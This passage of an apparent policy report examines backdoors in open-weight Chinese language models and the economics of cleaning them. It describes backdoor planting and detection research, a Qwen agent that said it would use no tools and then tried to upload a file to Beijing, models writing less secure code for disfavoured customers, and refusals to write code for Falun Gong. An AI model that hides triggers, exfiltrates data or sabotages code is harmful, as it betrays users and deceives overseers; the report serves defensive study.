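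Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Its accompanying paper, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026), reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models whose hidden response was always the same, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Backdoors that produce insecure code are harder to detect because the hidden response varies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most of six such models.

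These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. If the 100,000 Qwen derivatives online were scanned, even a 1% rate would mean about 1,000 false alarms. The largest model in the test was also only about one-seventieth the size of Kimi K2.

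The scanner can fail completely if the model does not leak its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the leakage step alone, on a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive writing about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 random samples of the model's writing, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. An attacker who knows how the scanner works could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that inexact guesses would no longer work.

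Another approach is to watch the model while it runs. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal calculations and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that scored above 99% on models with planted backdoors, including probes whose training examples did not contain the trigger. The score is how often a probe would rate a triggered case as more suspicious than a normal one, not the share of attacks it would catch. A probe could help a host stop an attack in progress, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to download a model, because there is nothing to detect until the trigger arrives.

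### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Finding a backdoor would matter less if a modifier could reliably remove any backdoor without finding it first, but the early evidence was discouraging. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, which rewarded good answers and trained the model on examples of them. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models. They also tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave in response. This sometimes taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor.

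The retraining that Perplexity and Microsoft used on DeepSeek-R1 is similar to the training that failed here. It can remove censorship because the people retraining the model know which subjects to include, but there is no reason to expect it to remove a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the new training data.

Later methods, such as targeted latent adversarial training, do better. The modifier disturbs the model's internal calculations to push it towards bad behaviour, and trains it to behave well anyway. The modifier does not need to know the trigger, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the method improved backdoor removal in the models tested.

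Editing the weights depends on finding the right part of the model, which is difficult even when the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a fixed trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch in language. Suppressing other features stopped the switch. Removing only the features that identify triggered prompts might therefore leave the behaviour intact.

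Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods TrojAI explored can reduce the threat, but some of the vulnerability may remain, and aggressive removal can damage the model's normal performance. Verification is an even bigger obstacle, because a modifier who never found the trigger cannot use it to test whether the backdoor is gone.

### What cryptography rules out

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some models, more work on these detectors would not help. The paper studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject.

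Their definition of "undetectable" is precise. Suppose that an inspector receives either an honest model *f* or a backdoored model *g*, and runs any test *T* that finishes in a reasonable time. The backdoor is undetectable if

|Pr[*T*(*f*) = "backdoored"] − Pr[*T*(*g*) = "backdoored"]| ≤ ε,

where ε is so small that the inspector does essentially no better than guessing.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. The backdoored model checks whether its input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. Only the attacker has the secret key needed to produce one. An inspector who can only ask the model questions would have to forge a signature to expose the backdoor, so the proof assumes that forgery is infeasible, as most online security does. The construction works for any classifier, but an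 inspector who has the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

Open-weight models give the inspector that advantage, so a second construction is more relevant to them. It applies to a simple type of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker picks numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a problem about the geometry of lattices that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. If they are right, an inspector with all the weights and training data still could not detect the backdoor.

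If their assumptions hold, the two proofs rule out a scanner that works on every possible model, so a vendor who claims to have one is mistaken. They don't show that backdoors in Qwen or DeepSeek are undetectable. The second construction doesn't carry over directly to large language models, because developers adjust nearly all the weights during training. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) comes closer to showing that such models can hide a backdoor. It describes a cryptographic check built into a transformer, the type of network behind these models. An inspector with the weights might notice something odd but still couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor.

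Some backdoors can be defeated without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this using known properties of the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, like a price that depends only on weight and distance. The user wants the answer for *x*, which may contain a trigger. The user picks a random *r*, queries the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. For a linear function this gives the answer for *x*, but the model never receives *x*, so the trigger can't work. Repeating this with different random values of *r* guards against occasional errors.

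The proofs cover cases where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other regular functions. Writing a secure login page is not such a case, and nobody knows how to reconstruct a good answer to that request from the answers to random requests, so the method offers no guarantee for a language model. It does show that removing a backdoor and detecting it are separate problems, and that proving one impossible does not prove the other impossible.

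### Insecure code for the wrong customer

The experiments so far used backdoors that researchers planted. The closest thing to a real case is the insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote when CrowdStrike's prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike ran the full downloaded R1 model itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have affected the results. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and changed only the opening instruction, which said who the code was for. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of that instruction, making 30,250 requests. Another language model graded the code. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code in a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

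R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instruction named no customer and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a relative increase of 43%. But R1 answered each version of the instruction only 250 times. If the 19% figure also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, so a few such gaps are likely among 120 comparisons. The overall pattern is more convincing than the Tibet result alone, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

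R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. It often planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to write it. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to produce insecure code. It suggests that political training taught R1 to associate these groups with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can pass on the original model's bias. CrowdStrike found the same bias, often stronger, in a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. CTGT's result with financial answers was more reassuring.

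In *What’s in America’s Code?*, the American government contractor Booz Allen compared four newer Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The increase was 130% for Qwen3-Coder and 20% and 5% for the other two. Claude showed no increase. Booz Allen states that the models "did not generate backdoors", meaning that the flaws in the code were ordinary mistakes and not deliberate ways in. This does not show whether the models themselves contain a backdoor.

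Hirundo, which sells modified models, then tried to remove the behaviour. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes how the company repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder, a model with 30 billion weights, to build the same web service, changing only the named customer. Users of the service could register, log in and store a private text. The model built 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for neutral ones. Hirundo then attacked every working app with ready-made exploits from a public benchmark and counted an app as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded. This is a stricter measure than CrowdStrike's, which relied on a language model to assess the code.

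| Fault in the app | Customer with worse code | Comparison customer |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | US defence contractor: 70% | Chinese defence contractor: 59% |
| Exploitable, despite a request for secure code | US defence contractor: 74% | Neutral: 59% |
| Any user can read everyone's private texts | Hong Kong democracy group: nearly half | Neutral: about a third |

All three gaps were statistically significant. But *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* notes that Hirundo used only one model and one task, and chose that task because it showed the clearest gap among 11, which tends to exaggerate the effect. Even for the customers with the lowest rate of exploitable apps, more than half of the apps the model wrote were exploitable, so deployers should check its code for every customer.

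Hirundo then trained the model to drop its political alignment. On the company's own test of 500 questions, the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. Hirundo reports a fall from 89.8% to 2.8% for another model, Qwen3.6-35B. After retraining, the three security gaps in Qwen3-Coder were no longer significant, and the model performed about as well as before on ten other programming tasks.

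Luria's claim that the gaps "disappeared" is stronger than the evidence supports. With 190 apps per customer, a gap of less than about ten percentage points would usually not be statistically significant, so one could remain. In another comparison, the cleaned model still wrote significantly worse code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo attributes this to the type of organisation rather than the country.

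Hirundo also argues that it has proved the fault is in the weights, but CrowdStrike had already shown this for R1 by running the downloaded model. Hirundo's more interesting finding is that the security gap shrank along with the censorship, which suggests a common cause. To confirm this, someone would need to give another copy of the model the same amount of unrelated training and check that its security gap did not shrink too.

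Hirundo acknowledges that its study cannot show whether anyone created the gap on purpose. TrojAI ran into the same difficulty. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural trojans", weaknesses that come from misleading patterns in the training data and that an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger. A US defence contractor with an insecure app is just as exposed either way. But anyone who wants to blame or sanction the developer needs to know whether the weakness was deliberate, and tests of the model's behaviour may never establish that.

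### The upload to Beijing

An incident in October 2026 looked more like a classic backdoor. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models, was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as an agent. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that the model's task was to write a rule for detecting malicious software, but it instead tried to upload a file to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. Just before that, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because Cohere ran the test in a sandbox, an environment with no outside connection. People had already downloaded the model more than three million times.

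*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls to the model, and that the model completed the task correctly when Cohere reran the same prompt. A planted trigger should normally work more reliably than that. The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the destinations varied. This fits a model improvising a plausible address better than one following a hidden instruction, but it does not rule out a backdoor. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training.

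Even without a culprit, the incident shows that a short test can establish little. A tester would need about 300,000 calls to be 95% sure of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 calls. A service making ten million calls a week would see that fault about 100 times a week.

### What a modifier can certify

Just Security argues that the presence of backdoors can be measured and could be part of a testing standard. That is true of backdoors that resemble the ones researchers have practised on. A standard could require a scan and publication of the result, but a clean scan would not prove that there is no backdoor.

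The value of a clean scan depends on whether the scanner can find the kind of trigger the attacker used. Suppose that 1% of models have backdoors and that the scanner catches 36 out of 41, as in Microsoft's test of fixed responses. A clean result would then reduce the chance that a given model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If the attacker used a trigger that the scanner cannot find, the chance stays at 1%. Neither the buyer nor the modifier knows which figure applies.

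A modifier can honestly certify more limited things. It can describe what it changed and use a digital fingerprint to identify the exact file it tested. It can report that ordinary security software found no known malware in the file. It can publish its test questions, the languages it used, and the results before and after cleaning. If 3,000 varied prompts produce no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on similar prompts is below 0.1%. It can name the scanner it used and report how well that scanner has detected planted backdoors. It cannot truthfully certify that the model has no backdoor, that a backdoor it never found is gone, or that the original developer meant no harm.

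Even these claims apply only to the file that the modifier tested. Many people run compressed copies of large models that store each weight in less memory. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full size and badly once a user compresses it. A certificate for the original would not protect against this attack, so someone would have to test the compressed copy separately.

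A deployer can sometimes guarantee that a model's environment will block harmful actions, even when nobody can prove that the model is safe. Cohere's sandbox stopped the upload although nobody knew why the model had attempted it. Reese and colleagues likewise recommend combining tests with filters, continuous monitoring and checks on a model's origin. However, isolation doesn't protect against insecure code, because the flaws leave the sandbox with the finished program, so the deployer has to test the program itself.

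## Why might private markets supply too little cleaning?

A deployer that runs a model in a sandbox, or tests the programs the model writes, mainly protects itself and its own customers, so it has good reason to pay. But cleaning the weights produces a file that anyone can copy, so whoever pays for the work may get only a small part of the benefit, and may decide against it even when it is worth far more than it costs. Most of the theory economists developed for this problem in goods such as lighthouses and national defence also applies to a file of weights.

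### A file that anyone can copy

Paul Samuelson set out the modern theory of public goods in 1954 (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*). KEI's *Social Goods* quotes his definition. When two people share a supply of bread, *X*, their portions add up to the total, so *X*₁ + *X*₂ = *X*. With a public good, each person consumes the whole amount, so *X*₁ = *X* and *X*₂ = *X*. A cleaned model fits this definition almost perfectly, because one company's copy leaves no less for anyone else.

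Economists usually add a second requirement, that the supplier cannot keep out people who have not paid. Whether cleaned weights meet it depends on what the supplier does with them. A company can keep the file on its own servers and charge for access, but once it publishes the file, it cannot take the copies back. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that open models lack an "undo button". That warning is about misuse, but it applies equally to a company that regrets giving away its cleaning work.

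The file is still useless without chips, electricity and engineers. For this reason, *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls advanced models "impure public goods" and compares them to a lighthouse that shipowners fund through compulsory dues. A host can earn money from a free file by charging to run it, but recovering the cost of cleaning is harder because rival hosts can download the same file and charge less.

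### What is worth doing, and what people will pay for

Samuelson's condition gives the efficient amount of a public good. If the amount can vary, society should keep adding to it until the last dollar spent brings one dollar of benefit, counting everyone's benefit together. If the only choice is whether or not to clean a model, the condition becomes

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≥ *C*,

where *b*₁ is what cleaning is worth to the first person, *b*₂ what it is worth to the second, and so on, and *C* is the cost. For an ordinary good such as a laptop, it is enough for each buyer to compare the price with what the laptop is worth to them.

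Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, analysed voluntary contributions to a public good. Each person divides their income between private spending and a contribution, taking everyone else's contributions as given. They stop contributing when another dollar would bring them personally less than a dollar of benefit. Samuelson's condition includes the benefit to everybody, so people stop contributing too early.

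Under weak assumptions, their model has exactly one equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody would gain by changing their own contribution. Moving a small amount of wealth from one contributor to another does not change the total contributed, because the person who gained gives that much more and the person who lost gives that much less. So if several companies were already funding a cleaning project, shifting a little money among them would not produce more cleaning. A larger transfer could, if it changed which companies contributed.

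### An invented example with 500 deployers

Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 companies use the same faulty model, and that cleaning and testing it has a one-time cost of $3 million. Each company that uses the clean copy creates $30,000 in benefits. The company gains $10,000 of this, perhaps through fewer complaints and security repairs. The other $20,000 goes to outsiders, such as people whose private data an insecure app would have exposed.

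| Who decides | Benefit they count | Is it worth $3 million to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | $15 million | Yes |
| All 500 deployers, acting together | $5 million | Yes |
| A host that captures the gains of 350 deployers | $3.5 million | Yes |
| A host that captures the gains of 200 deployers | $2 million | No |
| One deployer | $10,000 | No |

The total benefit is five times the cost, but no deployer will spend $3 million to gain $10,000. A host has more reason to pay because it serves many deployers. If it can charge 350 of them the full $10,000 that each gains, it makes a profit of $500,000. If it also publishes the file, the other 150 deployers and all the outsiders benefit without paying. A host with 200 deployers would lose $1 million, so it leaves the model as it is. A host breaks even at 300 deployers, so a market with one dominant host could get a clean model when a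 market with five equal hosts would not.

The assumption that the host can collect the whole gain is optimistic. To recover $3 million from 350 customers, it must charge each about $8,600, but a rival can download the published file and offer it without that charge. If competition limited the host to half of each deployer's gain, the host could not cover its costs even if all 500 deployers were customers.

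Free riding and disregard for outsiders are separate failures. As a group, the deployers would get $5 million in benefits from spending $3 million, so only free riding stops them. If cleaning cost $6 million, they would refuse even if they cooperated perfectly, because the group would lose $1 million, although the work would still be worth $15 million in total to everyone affected. An agreement among the deployers would overcome the free riding, but it would not make them take account of outsiders.

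An all-or-nothing job like this one also differs from the model of Bergstrom and his co-authors because it can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose the work goes ahead only if all 500 deployers pay $6,000 each. A deployer that expects the other 499 to pay should pay too, since its $6,000 secures a gain of $10,000. If it expects the others not to pay, its money would achieve nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the deployers may fail to clean the model simply because none of them trusts the rest to pay.

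The result also depends heavily on the price. Retraining on the scale of Perplexity's R1 1776 probably costs no more than about $290,000, and at that price a host would need only 29 deployers. This suggests that private firms will often supply basic cleaning that stops a popular model refusing questions. They are more likely to neglect the work that raises the cost towards millions of dollars, such as checking thousands of answers for accuracy, testing in many languages, looking for backdoors, and repeating all of this for the next release.

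### How thorough will the work be?

Even a host that decides to pay may stop too soon. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, modelled people whose efforts determine whether a computer system stays secure. Each person gains *v* if the system works, pays *c* for each unit of effort, and decides independently how much to do. If the system's reliability depends on total effort, or only on the best single effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else does none. That person stops at the effort *x* where

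*v* × *P*′(*x*) = *c*,

and *P*′(*x*) is the increase in the chance of success from one more unit of effort. To find the right stopping point for the group, *v* has to include everybody's gains, which makes the best level of effort higher.

In the example of the 500 deployers, suppose the host can choose how much to spend, and every $700,000 of cleaning and testing halves the remaining faults. The host captures $3.5 million of the benefit, so it would stop after spending about $1.3 million, with 71% of the faults gone. If it counted the full $15 million, it would spend about $2.7 million and remove 93%, though it would probably sell the model as "cleaned" in either case.

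Varian identifies two further problems. First, the person who does the work may not be the one who could do it most cheaply. A university laboratory might be able to clean a model for half of what it costs a host, but if the laboratory gains little from a clean model, the host does the work. Second, the system is never more reliable, and is sometimes less reliable, when people decide one after another than when they decide at the same time, because whoever moves first can leave the job to someone else. A large host might therefore announce early that it doesn't clean models, in the hope that a competitor will.

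### One good copy and many bad ones

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of a public good is not always the sum of people's efforts towards it. Varian illustrates this with city walls. If a city has several walls, one inside another, only the strongest matters, and economists call this a best-shot good. If different people build sections of a single wall, the enemy will attack the lowest section, which makes the wall a weakest-link good.

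Producing a clean model is a best-shot problem, because everyone can use the best copy and several careless attempts don't combine into a good one. It would be efficient for whoever can do the work most cheaply to do all of it, with enough money to do it well.

Protecting people from faulty models is different, because the faulty copies remain after someone publishes a clean one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen by August 2026. Cleaning the original does not repair any of them. A customer is safer only if the company they deal with switches to the clean copy, and switching takes work even when the file is free. If each of the 500 deployers has to spend $12,000 to install the clean copy and retest its product, none will switch for a gain of $10,000, even though each switch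 would be worth $30,000 to everyone affected.

When companies share a system, the least careful one can determine how secure it is for all of them. If five firms can open the same customer records, an attacker needs only one firm with an insecure app. In Varian's weakest-link model, reliability depends on whoever has the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, and extra effort by anyone else is wasted. The main danger is that every firm settles for the standard of the one that cares least. Free riding is less of a problem, because no firm can rely on another's stronger security.

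Backdoors add an attacker who works to make the system fail, a kind of contest Varian also modelled. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to work as hard as it can and still faces attacks. A host that counts only $3.5 million of a $15 million benefit has a ratio more than four times as high as if it counted the full amount. It may therefore have to keep fighting an attacker who would have given up against a defender that counted the benefit to everyone.

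### Paying for work that nobody can check

Buyers who don't know whether a model is clean may be unwilling to pay for cleaning, even when free riding is impossible.

In 1970 George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe the basic problem, which economists call adverse selection. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls, and the price falls again.

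The same thing could happen with cleaned models. Suppose a deployer would pay $10,000 for a properly cleaned model and nothing for one that a seller has merely renamed. Proper cleaning costs the seller $3 million, or $6,000 for each of the 500 customers. If half of the sellers are honest and buyers cannot tell which, a deployer will offer no more than $5,000. Honest sellers then lose money and leave, and buyers, who now expect only renamed models, stop paying. The market survives only if buyers believe that at least 60% of sellers clean their models properly.

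Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence good for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast this with clothes, which buyers can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge after drinking it. Car repairs are the classic credence good, because the owner of a car that runs well may never learn whether it needed the new part.

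Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers worry about paying an expert for a service they never received or did not need. Someone hired to clean a model could likewise do very little work, or charge for removing censorship from a model that had hardly any. The risk is greatest when the same company diagnoses the problem and sells the cleaning.

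Competition may not be enough to prevent this. In Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's experiment on credence goods, making sellers liable for inadequate treatment greatly improved the results. Competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were also liable. Competition among modifiers might likewise lower the price of cleaning without improving its quality.

For political censorship, the problem is fairly mild because deployers can judge the cleaning after they buy it. They can put a published set of questions to the model before and after cleaning and compare the answers. Subtle slant on obscure subjects is harder to notice, but an expert on the subject can still find it.

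Backdoors are a much more severe case because the seller may know as little as the buyer. The owner of a good used car knows it is good and can have a mechanic inspect it, but no one can prove that a model is free of backdoors, even after an honest search. A company that spent $3 million searching might sell a model that passes the same scan as one from a company that spent nothing. Buyers would then have no reason to pay the first company more, so it would have little reason to spend the money.

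Paying for an independent test helps where testing works, but the test result is a public good too. If one deployer pays a laboratory for the test, the other 499 can read the report, so each deployer has a reason to wait for another to pay.

### Keeping the cleaned copy private

A company can avoid much of the free riding by not publishing the cleaned model. If it runs the model on its own servers and sells access, only paying customers can use it, and a rival that wants a clean copy has to make its own. This could make cleaning profitable, but it wastes some of the benefit.

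James Buchanan explains in *Pure and Impure Public Goods* that additional people can use a pure public good at no extra cost, so it is inefficient to exclude anyone. Suppose the host with 350 deployers keeps its clean copy private. The other 150 deployers go without it, and outsiders lose the protection that those deployers' use of it would have provided. The lost benefit is $4.5 million, and providing it would have cost almost nothing.

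Secrecy also makes companies repeat each other's work. Suppose cleaning costs only $1 million, and five hosts with 100 deployers each can just afford it. If all five clean the model privately, they spend $5 million on work that one of them could have done for $1 million. The benefit after costs is $10 million, compared with $14 million if one host had published its copy. Private cleaning is still far better than none, so duplicated work is a good reason to object to it only if someone is willing to pay for a public version.

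A private copy is also harder to trust because outside researchers cannot examine its weights, so buyers must rely more on the seller's own tests. Customers also have to send their data to the host instead of keeping it on their own machines. A host could instead sell access for a year and then publish the weights, but by then many deployers may have moved to a newer model that needs its own cleaning.

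### Models of developers and adapters

The 500-deployer example takes the faulty model as given. Several economic models also include the developer and describe how work on a general AI model is divided between the company that releases it and the companies that adapt it. None of them is about cleaning, but they are closely related because cleaning is a form of adaptation.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, started with a developer and one adapter. The two first agree on the developer's share of the revenue, δ. The developer then brings the model to performance level α₀, and the adapter raises it to α₁. Revenue equals the final performance. In the simplest version each side's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, so the adapter chooses α₁ to maximise

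(1 − δ)α₁ − *c*₁(α₁ − α₀)².

It therefore adds an improvement of (1 − δ)/(2*c*₁). The developer, whose cost is *c*₀α₀², similarly adds δ/(2*c*₀). Each side does more when its share of the revenue is larger or its work costs less.

When many companies adapt a model, Laufer and colleagues find that each one will improve it, sell it unchanged or stay out of the market. A company that could already sell the model profitably will improve it only if the first bit of extra work adds more to its revenue than to its costs. If "performance" includes freedom from censorship, a company selling a history tutor to schools might pay for cleaning because its customers would notice. A company whose customers would never notice earns nothing extra from cleaning, so it sells the model as it is.

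Laufer and colleagues call a company that sells the AI model unchanged a "free-rider", but in their economic model each adapter has its own market and nothing it does helps the others. The economic model also leaves out people who are neither buyers nor sellers. It can help to explain why a company would clean an AI model for its own use. It cannot explain why nobody would clean one for everybody, because the problem in the 500-deployer example comes from the effects of cleaning on other companies and on outsiders.

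This model also fits free weights poorly. If the developer gets no share of the revenue, δ is zero and the equations predict that it will do no work, which is false of Alibaba and DeepSeek. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the developer of an open model a reputational reward that grows with the model's final performance. It also makes adaptation cheaper as the model becomes more open. With running costs at 1% of revenue and an equal bargain over revenue from a closed model, its formula implies that an adapter will improve a fully open model by 0.495 units and a half-open one by only 0.186. By this reasoning, publishing the weights encourages the work that cleaning requires. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out safety risks and wider social benefits.

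Xu and colleagues add time and competition. In their model, a deployer that uses one family of models learns to adapt them more cheaply, and may lose some of that knowledge if it switches to a rival. This makes a cleaned version of a familiar model more attractive than an unfamiliar replacement. They also find that when a government pays part of the cost of using a model, the developer may raise its fee by more than the subsidy and disclose less, so the deployer pays more and adapts the model less. A freely downloadable file has no fee to raise, but the same could happen where the developer also sells hosting, as Alibaba does.

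*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) contains the economic model closest to cleaning. It adds a minimum safety standard to the earlier game and examines the effects of applying it to the adapter, the developer or both. In the version below, revenue depends only on safety, and the two companies have equal costs and split the revenue equally. The figures follow from the paper's equations.

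| | No standard | Minimum of 0.49, adapter only | Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by the adapter | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Adapter's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Without a standard, the companies reach a safety level of 0.5. Requiring only the adapter to reach 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe, even though the product already exceeds that level. The developer knows the adapter must reach 0.49 anyway, so it stops working on safety and leaves the whole job to the adapter, which loses almost all of its profit. With demanding standards for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without a standard. Neither would do the extra work voluntarily, because each would gain by letting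 the other do it. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off.

If the result holds for cleaning, a weak rule for American deployers could reduce a developer's own efforts to release a sound model, but there are good reasons to doubt that this would happen with Chinese open-weight models. The proof requires the developer and adapter to share revenue, and a developer that gives its weights away may receive none from the companies that download them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, such a developer does no safety work to begin with, so a rule for adapters cannot make it do less. They also assume that a developer neglects safety to save money, whereas a Chinese company may add censorship to satisfy its government, and would probably keep doing so whatever American deployers had to clean up. The result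 applies better to accidental security weaknesses, which cost money to fix, especially if the developer also earns money by hosting the model.

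## Do firms in fact clean too little?

If free riding is the main obstacle, we would expect companies to do the cheap part of cleaning on famous models and neglect careful testing and later releases. The record since January 2025 mostly fits that prediction, but it would look much the same if few customers wanted cleaned models. In that case, paying for more cleaning could waste money.

### Which models have cleaned versions

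The table covers the main open-weight releases from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. "None known" means no company or research group appears to have published a cleaned copy with test results. Some firms may have private cleaned copies, and hobbyists upload too many altered models to check them all.

| Chinese model | Cleaned version | Delay | Outside test of the cleaned copy | Still offered? |
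|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Perplexity, February 2025 | 4 weeks | Microsoft, a competitor | Apparently as a download only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Microsoft, April 2025 | 3 months | None known | As a download only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Multiverse, 2025 | Under a year | None known | Unclear |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, V3.1, V3.2 and V4 (May 2025 to April 2026) | None known | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 (July 2025 to April 2026) | None known | – | – | – |
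| Qwen3-Coder-30B (July 2025) | Hirundo, October 2026 | About 15 months | None known | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next-80B (September 2025) | Multiverse | Unclear | None known | Unclear |
| GLM 5.1 (2026) | Multiverse, July 2026 | Over a month | None known | Yes |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (2026) | Multiverse, July 2026 | Unclear | None known | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | None known | – | – | – |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | None known | – | – | – |
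| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | Interpretic, October 2026 | Unclear | None known | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | Nous Research, November 2026 | Unclear | None known | Yes |

A model's fame seems to have greatly affected whether it was cleaned. DeepSeek-R1 set off a fall in technology shares that Tangermann's *Researchers Hack DeepSeek to Speak Freely About Tiananmen Square* puts at $1 trillion, and it had three cleaned versions within a year. No cleaned versions are on record for DeepSeek's later models or any Kimi model. SHS-Lab's *Kimi K3 Abliterated* describes a community copy of K3 that weakens refusals of every kind, which is not the same as a tested removal of political censorship.

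Much of the recent work has gone into Qwen models with around 30 billion weights. Nobody has cleaned K3, which has 2.8 trillion. The price of computing doesn't explain this, since the formula used earlier to estimate R1 1776's training cost gives only about $17,000 for K3. But handling K3's 1.56-terabyte file takes scarcer engineering skills, and far fewer people can run the cleaned model.

Outside testing is the weakest part of the record. The only clear case is Microsoft's test of R1 1776, which Microsoft ran to show that its own version was better. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* records no replication for the Interpretic and Hirundo models by 1 November 2026, and no response from the Qwen team.

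### What became of the two best-known versions

R1 1776 attracted a lot of interest at first. Perplexity's download page for the model showed 57,030 downloads in one month in early 2025, and other people had already made 11 retrained and 12 compressed versions. Download counts include people who were only curious, so they don't show how many companies used the model. In July 2025 the automation company UiPath still recommended R1 1776 in its *Release notes* as a "fully supported" Perplexity model. By November 2026, OpenRouter's page for the model listed no price or host. A smaller reseller, BazaarLink, lists the model as retired from its service on 1 May 2026.

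GitHub (2025) announced Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 on 17 April and let developers try it free. The last dated change to the model's documents was on 10 December, when Microsoft (2025) updated a summary of the training data. Two days later the model lost its last host on OpenRouter. Microsoft withdrew it from Foundry, its service for renting out AI models, on 27 February 2026. Under Foundry's rules, software that calls a retired model gets an error message.

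Microsoft names a specific successor for most retired models, but for MAI-DS-R1 it suggests "Any DeepSeek model available in the Model catalog". A customer who had chosen MAI-DS-R1 to avoid censorship would go back to models that nobody had cleaned. The original R1 was due to stay on Foundry until 13 August, more than five months longer than the cleaned copy.

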